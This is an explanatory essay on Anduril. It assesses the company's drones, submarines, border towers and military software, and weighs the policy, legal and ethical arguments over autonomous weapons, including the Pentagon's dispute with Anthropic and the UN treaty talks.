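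An Anduril spokesperson also told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not say how those flights ended. If the average flight lasted two hours, that would be about 1,000 flights, and the total hours would be about the same whether two of them had crashed or a hundred. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed, so neither source provides a failure rate. A drone would have to complete about 300 flights in a row without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a hundred flights.

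The figures for Ghost X are more useful because they include the number of flights. According to Chomsky, Anduril says one brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights. The company does not give the number of crashes, but if the one in Germany was the brigade's only crash, the rate would be about 0.25 percent of flights, which is very good for a small military drone. Anduril also says the brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without Ghost X, but does not explain what it measured. A division spokesperson told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

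TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) reports Luckey's reply that the Oregon fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site. That number is very strange, because the fire burned 22 acres, which would make the site 11 million acres, or about a sixth of Oregon. Perhaps he was counting the airspace in which drones may fly. He makes a fairer point that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons.

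Frequent failures are acceptable in prototype weapons, because engineers who crash ten cheap prototypes in a year will probably learn more than engineers who spend that year avoiding one crash. That reasoning can excuse Anvil's fire and Fury's engine problem. It is much less convincing for Altius, which Anduril had described as battle-ready and had already sold to Ukraine and Taiwan. The Eglin test was also a basic check of whether the drone could take flight and conduct surveillance after an aircraft released it.

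Frequent test failures are also useful only if engineers have time to study them. WIRED interviewed 37 current and former employees and contractors, all of whom spoke anonymously. A former worker on the Altius drone said that tests sometimes came so quickly that nobody had processed the data from the last one before the next began. Three people said that parts such as the drone's wing were sometimes misaligned or malfunctioning after assembly. Some of those interviewed considered the problems normal for a growing company. Anduril declined to answer WIRED's questions, saying that some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading and that the magazine had relied too heavily on former employees.

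### From prototypes to production

By WIRED's count, Anduril has delivered several hundred Sentry towers, hundreds of Roadrunners, a couple of thousand small drones and at least four Dive submarines, excluding software and classified orders. That is substantial output for a company founded in 2017, but far less than the tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year that Brose promised from the Ohio plant.

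Moving to mass production has been hard at Anduril's rocket-motor factory in Mississippi, which by early October 2025 could make motors but not yet in quantity. When the company held a ribbon-cutting for its mass-production building there that August, only about half the necessary equipment was installed and working, according to WIRED's sources. Anduril said it had test-fired more than 700 motors, but all of them came from an older prototype building where senior engineers oversaw the work closely. The Pentagon, which wanted a third American supplier, gave the factory a second grant on October 2. The next day, Anduril missed a deadline to deliver six inert motors, which contain no live propellant.

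### Fury

Fury first flew on October 31, 2025, in a company test for the Air Force. Anduril says this was 556 days after development began, according to Cushman in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*. Luckey has said that no fighter since the Korean War went from prototype contract to test flight faster. Both timelines leave out earlier design work by Blue Force Technologies, which was developing the aircraft as a stand-in for enemy jets in training before Anduril bought the company in 2023. The first flight was also delayed from the summer, and General Atomics' rival jet flew earlier, in August.

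Cushman calls the flight semi-autonomous. Jason Levin, Anduril's engineering chief for aircraft, told Aerospace America in *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* that after one push of a button Fury took off, flew its mission and landed "all on its own." Either way, the aircraft flew a planned route, which is impressive for a first flight but much easier than mission autonomy, in which aircraft plan together.

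Anduril lost the first contest to supply Fury's mission autonomy. In 2025 the Air Force chose software from Shield AI for Fury and from RTX for the General Atomics jet. Anduril rebuilt its own software and flew it on Fury in February 2026. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the Air Force now buys such software separately from the aircraft and selected six companies to provide it in June 2026. This arrangement is good for the Air Force, which can replace poor software without replacing the jet. It is awkward for Anduril because the company has always presented software as its main advantage, and Fury could now succeed with another company's software.

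The same month, the Air Force awarded development and production contracts for both jets. It said the awards came months early because both aircraft had met its requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In July, Fury fired a missile in a test, and the first Fury built in Ohio left the production line (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). Anduril says the line can deliver up to 150 jets a year, though the number it builds will depend on orders (The Jerusalem Post, *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*).

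By September, Fury had flown beside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed jets operating as a team (Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). The Air Force therefore ordered production before Fury had shown it could do its main job. Ordering early gets aircraft sooner to pilots, who may find problems that testers would miss. But the Air Force may have to pay to modify jets it already owns, as it did with the F-35.

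### Ghost Shark and Dive-LD

Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine for Australia's navy, is probably Anduril's best result so far. In May 2022 the company agreed to build three prototypes in three years. It showed the first in April 2024, and in 2025 Australia's defense industry minister said the prototype contract had finished a year early. In September 2025 the government ordered "dozens" for A$1.7 billion, with the first due to enter service in early 2026.

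This looks even better when compared with Boeing's Orca, the US Navy's comparable submarine. In 2022 government auditors found Orca at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost. The comparison is rough because the two programs had different requirements, but those differences probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

The Australian evidence is about the delivery of the Ghost Shark submarine, and it comes from a government that helped pay for the project and has an interest in calling it a success. Ghost Shark's range, noise level and breakdown rate are secret. In October 2026 the government said it would arm the submarines with up to 12 naval mines and with Altius drones, so Altius's reliability now also matters to Australia.

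Ghost Shark grew out of Dive-LD, a smaller submarine that Anduril acquired when it bought Dive Technologies. WIRED describes Dive-LD as still in the prototype stage, with final assembly at a new factory in Rhode Island.

### Army software and headsets

In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril about $100 million to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which is meant to put a division's maps, messages and sensor data into one system. Soldiers were already trying out the prototype that September, when the Army's chief technology officer for the program criticized its security in a memo. "We cannot control who sees what," the technology officer wrote, adding that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the data, regardless of clearance. The technology officer told officials to treat the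 prototype as "very high risk."

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. It later said the reviews had found vulnerabilities in the testing environment and that the team had corrected them within weeks. The Army's chief information officer also said the team had dealt with the problems. The trial was useful because an early review found serious faults before anyone used the system in war. But controlling who can read what is a basic requirement for military software, so it is odd that the prototype lacked it. The Army signed the $20 billion enterprise contract six months later, so it was evidently satisfied.

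The headsets have a longer history of problems. In 2021, Microsoft won a contract worth up to nearly $22 billion to supply the Army with IVAS, a headset that overlays maps and night vision on a soldier's view. In an independent operational test in 2022, most of the soldiers reported symptoms such as headaches, nausea and eyestrain. Anduril took over the contract in 2025, so those soldiers were testing Microsoft's design. The Army will not field any version of IVAS.

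The replacement for IVAS is a program called Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025 the Army gave Anduril $159 million to develop a prototype, and gave a larger award to a competitor, Rivet. Anduril is working with Meta on EagleEye, which builds the display and computer into a helmet or a pair of glasses. Anduril showed EagleEye in October 2025, but the public evidence of how well it works is still mostly company demonstrations. IVAS failed when ordinary soldiers wore it for hours, and EagleEye has not yet been tested that way.

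### The border towers

Anduril's towers have been in daily use longer than any of its other products. The first figures came from the 2018 trial on the Texas ranch, where the system helped agents catch 55 people and seize 982 pounds of marijuana in ten weeks, Steven Levy reported in WIRED that year. The figures were promising for a year-old company, but they do not include how many people crossed unseen or how many of the 55 the agents would have caught anyway. Three years later, *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) still described the towers as relatively unproven and said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had not worked out how to measure success.

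*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an investigation published in MIT Technology Review in September 2026, compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 surveillance towers. More than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). More than 110 of them died within range of towers that Anduril had built since 2021. The others died within range of towers from other makers, chiefly Elbit Systems and General Dynamics.

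Anduril's share of the deaths is thus roughly a tenth, but this doesn't show that its towers are better, because they are newer and have had fewer years in which someone could die nearby. A fair comparison would divide each maker's deaths by the number of towers and the years they had stood, and allow for how many people cross at each place. The investigation also had to estimate when towers went up, because CBP does not publish a full map, and *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review regards its total as an undercount.

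A death within range also doesn't prove that a tower failed. A hill may have blocked the camera, agents may not have answered an alert, or the person may have died despite a search. In California, reporters counted at least 138 cases in four years, and more than half of the remains lay where a camera would have had a clear view, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Terrain is therefore a poor explanation for most of those deaths, but the findings don't show whether the towers missed these people or agents ignored the alerts.

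The hardest case for Anduril to dismiss is that of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three of its towers. Workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did, and he was later found dead of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. Border Patrol agents and officials told the reporters that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. Anduril's reply was true in general but did not explain what happened to Morales. The company said that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed anything.

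Towers might also cause deaths even when they work as intended. Coda Story reports that researchers at the University of Arizona and Earlham College found in a 2019 study that surveillance in southern Arizona had pushed migrants onto more dangerous desert routes. The study predates most of Anduril's towers, so it is evidence about border surveillance in general. If the effect is real, though, a tower that detects people more reliably could push more of them onto those routes.

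CBP could settle much of this from its own records by checking, for each death, whether a tower detected the person, whether it sent an alert, and what the agents did next. Sources told the reporters that the agency has never done such an audit, although it has been able to since at least 2015. CBP plans to add nearly 1,500 towers by 2034.

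## Should weapons be allowed to choose their own targets?

### The Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy on them, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides where to release a weapon, for how long and against what may already have exercised enough judgment.

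The directive sets four main conditions:

1. Realistic tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
2. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.
3. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
4. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

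The fourth condition has a large exemption. A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends a staffed base or a crewed ship against objects such as incoming missiles and drones. That describes much of Anduril's counter-drone business, so the Pentagon could buy, without those officials' approval, a supervised Roadrunner that chooses which drones to attack. The directive does not cover mines. Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the policy to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

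The rules are now under revision. On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

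CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the update to treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter a great deal for Lattice because the current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only finds and recommends targets.

Meanwhile, demand for such systems is growing. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

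### What Anduril's leaders say about human control

Anduril's leaders agree that people should be accountable for what its weapons do, but they describe the person's role differently. Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that an accountable person should be in the loop for every decision that could involve lethal force. In July 2024, Schimpf similarly said in Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* that AI weapons were "not about taking humans out of the loop" and should make human decision-makers more effective and more accountable.

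In the same report, Luckey said the Altius drone has a "brain" that lets it find and recognize targets and then dive into them. That could still fit Schimpf's principle if a person approves the target before the dive, but Luckey was promoting the drone's ability to work without a pilot. In a talk that autumn, he attacked the idea that robots should never decide who dies. An Anduril spokesperson then told TechCrunch that Luckey did not mean robots should be programmed to kill people on their own.

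By April 2025 Luckey was less cautious. He told a TED audience, "I love killer robots," according to the transcript of *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025). He said in CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene. A kill switch keeps a human on the loop, which is a weaker promise than the one Stephens made in 2023.

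Brose's language is closer to Luckey's. In *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (Douthat and Brose, 2026), he described Fury as maneuvering and firing weapons "under the supervision of human beings." He also called Lattice a fire-control system, "because you are literally controlling acts of violence through software." He said Lattice gives a weapon its task if the human operator intends it to.

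Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the company more credit in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), writing that Lattice proposes lethal action but does not authorize it. He calls this a human-on-the-loop design, although a system that must wait for approval has a human in the loop. The distinction is important for a legal review, and Anduril's public documentation doesn't make clear which design Lattice uses. Anduril's executives also give different answers about whether a person must approve every attack.

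### Old weapons and smarter mines

Luckey begins his case for autonomous weapons by arguing that they have long existed. At TED, he said people who want to keep Pandora's box closed are really asking to "shove it back in." His examples included pit traps, anti-ship mines, missiles that home in on enemy radars, and the Aegis system and close-in guns that can defend warships automatically.

He is right about the history, and it is the main reason a ban on every weapon that fits the definition of "autonomous" would be hard to defend. Navies would lose defenses they have relied on for decades. But most of these older weapons are built to detect something very distinctive. A radar gives off a signal that no school bus does, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. Finding military vehicles in a town is much harder for a drone.

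Older weapons also made mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Human approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made the decision themselves when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They misread the situation even though the ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing.

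Luckey's best-known argument is about mines. He told CBS News that there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armor. He said the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons." Opponents reply that governments can also choose not to use the weapon. Most of the world's governments have made that choice for antipersonnel mines, under a 1997 treaty that the United States never joined. But the treaty doesn't ban mines meant for vehicles, so this reply doesn't fully answer Luckey's example.

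An example with invented numbers shows both the strength and the limit of his argument. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks use a road in a day. A simple mine explodes under the first vehicle to reach it, so there is a 99 percent chance that it hits civilians. A smart mine with a classifier that recognizes 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks would flag about 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles that day. This is far better than the simple mine, but slightly more than half of its targets would still be civilians.

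The school-bus argument thus strongly supports adding a classifier to a weapon that an army would have used anyway, because the software can then only prevent attacks. It is much weaker support for sending out a weapon to find targets that nobody has looked at, because the software then causes the attack.

The 1 percent error rate in that example also applies only in conditions like those in the tests. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight Marines tried to reach a sensor trained to detect people walking. Some somersaulted and two hid under a cardboard box. The sensor missed all of them. An enemy who discovers a trick like this can use it on every copy of the software.

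Luckey answers that Anduril can update its weapons "at the speed of code." This is an advantage when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, as in Ukraine. But an updated weapon is not quite the one that passed its tests. The directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Thorough reviews are hard to combine with frequent updates, which is why Gallego's question about shortened testing matters.

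### What the laws of war ask for

Even a weapon that classified every target correctly could carry out an unlawful attack. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon might correctly identify a tank parked beside a crowded hospital, but whether it may fire depends on how much destroying the tank matters to the battle, which can't be determined from a camera image.

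Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made this a central objection in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, replied the next year that the law binds the people who use a weapon, and that a commander can often make the judgment in advance. For example, a commander might know that a stretch of sea contains only warships. Schmitt seems right that autonomous weapons can be lawful in some settings. But his answer also implies tight limits, because the commander's judgment holds only while the situation stays as expected, and the situation could easily change during a submarine mission lasting months.

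The Red Cross has taken a middle position since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For the rest, it would restrict what they can target and where and how long they can operate. None of these critics' arguments depends on who makes the weapon, and Human Rights Watch and Schmitt had their exchange before Anduril existed.

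### Jamming, speed and the kill switch

Luckey says that people who want remote control for everything haven't thought about scale or jamming. In a large war, there won't be enough operators for every machine to have its own, and an enemy can defeat a remotely piloted weapon by cutting its link. The timing problem in base defense supports his case on speed, and the war in Ukraine supports it on jamming.

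A kill switch also needs a communications link, which jamming can block. Luckey told CBS News that Anduril's large submarine could carry out a months-long mission "without communicating with it." Nobody ashore can stop a submarine that is out of contact. Anduril could program it to abandon an attack unless certain conditions hold. That might be a good safeguard, but it would rely on more software rather than a person.

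Controlling many aircraft at once causes a similar problem. Luckey would like "one guy command and controlling 100 aircraft." If the operator had to answer one question an hour about each aircraft, and each question took 30 seconds, answering them would take 50 minutes of every hour. Two questions an hour about each aircraft would be more than the operator could handle.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for long periods and then catching its rare mistake in seconds. Mako likewise lists automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine's recommendation, among the risks that remain with Lattice. Anduril replies that a clear display helps operators understand what the software recommends. That should help with deliberate attacks, but it will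 help less when a hundred aircraft all need attention, the situation Luckey says he is designing for.

### China and the spread of cheap weapons

Luckey opened his TED talk with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. He said China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity and that AI is the only way to keep up with its numbers. He argued that if the United States doesn't lead, authoritarian governments will, and they won't share its ethical concerns. He expects strength in autonomous weapons to prevent the war because he thinks governments fight only when each side believes it can win.

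The claim about rivals is plausible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes the same argument for giving more autonomy to armed drones and underwater vehicles, according to The Republic. But the argument supports building only some autonomous weapons. A country can match China in drone interceptors and missile production while still requiring human approval for attacks on people.

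The deterrence argument also has a weakness, because satellites can count ships and aircraft but can't show how good their software is. If both sides trust their own secret software, they may disagree more about who would win. Machines may also escalate a crisis. In a RAND war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single war game is thin evidence, though, because the players may not make the choices governments would.

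Cheap weapons also spread beyond the leading countries. Brose told Douthat that Iran was still able to fight largely because it could build one-way attack drones and robotic boats, and that new American systems would bring only "a fleeting advantage." This is a good argument for buying weapons faster, but also a reason to expect that other governments and armed groups will copy any weapon Anduril makes cheap. Luckey wants the United States to become "the world gun store" for its allies, which would speed up the spread.

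Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2024) that venture capital brings its demand for rapid growth into military affairs and pushes governments to adopt new weapons before anyone has shown they are needed. The paper discusses Anduril by name. Anduril's valuation assumes much larger orders, which gives its leaders a motive to stress urgency, but that motive isn't evidence of whether China is a threat.

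### Who answers for a mistake

Luckey says the right question about each weapon is whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force." The directive also makes the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, and that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about legal responsibility in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

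Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a bus. The commander relied on a weapon that senior officials had approved. The operator had six seconds to object. The company had updated the weapon the week before, and the testers had examined the earlier version. Each of them has a reasonable excuse, and American law makes it difficult to sue a military contractor over a design the government approved.

Sparrow's argument is less persuasive for today's weapons than for the very independent machines he had in mind. A military can decide in advance that the commander who releases a weapon answers for what it does, as a ship's captain answers for the ship. But this rule would be fair only if commanders knew the weapon's error rates and investigators had full records of what it did. Anduril publishes no error rates for its weapons, and a Lattice entity record names only the last source to change a label.

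### Stephens on faith and just war

Trae Stephens, a Christian, has defended Anduril's work in religious terms. In their essay *Choose Good Quests* (2022), he and Markie Wagner urged successful founders to take on hard problems that matter instead of easy, lucrative ones. He has also appealed to the just-war tradition, which concerns when war is justified and how it may be fought. He argues, roughly, that if some wars are just, someone has to make weapons for them, and that accurate weapons meet the tradition's standards better than crude ones because they kill fewer bystanders.

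In a speech to G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." His objection doesn't depend on error rates, so making the weapons more accurate wouldn't resolve it. In his view, a decision to kill must be made by someone who can understand what a life is worth and can decide not to take it.

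Francis's point is strong when the target is a person but weak when it is an unmanned drone. The Red Cross makes much the same distinction. Stephens's 2023 statement to Swisher is also compatible with that distinction, so his view may be closer to Francis's than Luckey's is.

Stephens's argument is weaker on when to go to war. Luckey says that autonomy "puts a lot fewer American lives at risk." That is very good in a war that has to be fought, but it also makes it easier for a government to start an unnecessary one.

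### The Anthropic dispute

Luckey's last premise is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses technology. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested that premise.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michael accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex," and the Pentagon threatened the company's $200 million contract (Fortune, 2026). Amodei wanted the weapons limit because human soldiers can refuse illegal orders. With fully autonomous weapons, he said, "we don't necessarily have those protections" (Salon, 2026).

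Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Luckey supported the decision. He said anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond what elected leaders require wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). He also worried that officers would have to check each operation against a "patchwork" of different companies' rules (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

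The patchwork of company terms is a fair concern, because a commander shouldn't have to consult five sets of them during an attack. The charge of corporate rule is harder to sustain, because Anthropic was refusing to supply something and couldn't stop the Pentagon from getting it elsewhere. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements almost at once. Luckey told Axios that somebody could probably have gotten "something equivalent to those policies" with more tact. If so, the terms were acceptable and the dispute was partly about how they were negotiated.

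In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, leaders in defense, business and technology accepted that the government has the power to exclude risky suppliers but called its use here "a category error." Punishing a company for its terms goes well beyond choosing another supplier.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both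 rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and don't decide who should set the limits on autonomous weapons.

Luckey's argument also depends on elected officials having set limits. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the executive branch can rewrite the main policy on them by itself. Michael says the Pentagon is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Those procedures may be sensible, but Congress will not have voted on them. Anduril also lobbies the lawmakers whose decisions it says companies should follow.

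### What Anduril says about frontier AI

Anduril's leaders have said fairly little in public about the risks of the most advanced AI models. Luckey told CBS News that AI going rogue was "something to be aware of," but he was much more worried about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology." Brose described the leading AI companies to Douthat mainly as partners eager to work with Anduril because it has military data they can't find on the internet.

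Luckey's ranking of the dangers is reasonable for a small drone, whose narrow software has no plans of its own. It is less reassuring for a network in which general-purpose models summarize battlefield information and suggest tasks to many weapons. His fear of evil people with mediocre technology is also one of the better arguments for controlling who gets cheap autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks and the US-China understanding

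Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments still haven't agreed on how to define these weapons.

Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would start negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned beforehand that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. A dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed on Russia, stalled the opening. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in *98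 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

That was not enough under a consensus rule. On November 20 the conference decided that experts would keep drafting rules until 2028 and would recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The Red Cross, which called for an immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear one. Its president took the case to the UN Security Council four days later (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with antipersonnel mines, but probably without the United States and Russia, which both voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2025.

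The United States and China may have agreed on a narrower rule. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that neither government put that in a written statement. Even a written agreement that humans must be "involved" would permit almost anything the two militaries now plan, since a commander who launches a hundred drones and lets them choose their targets has been involved in the decision.
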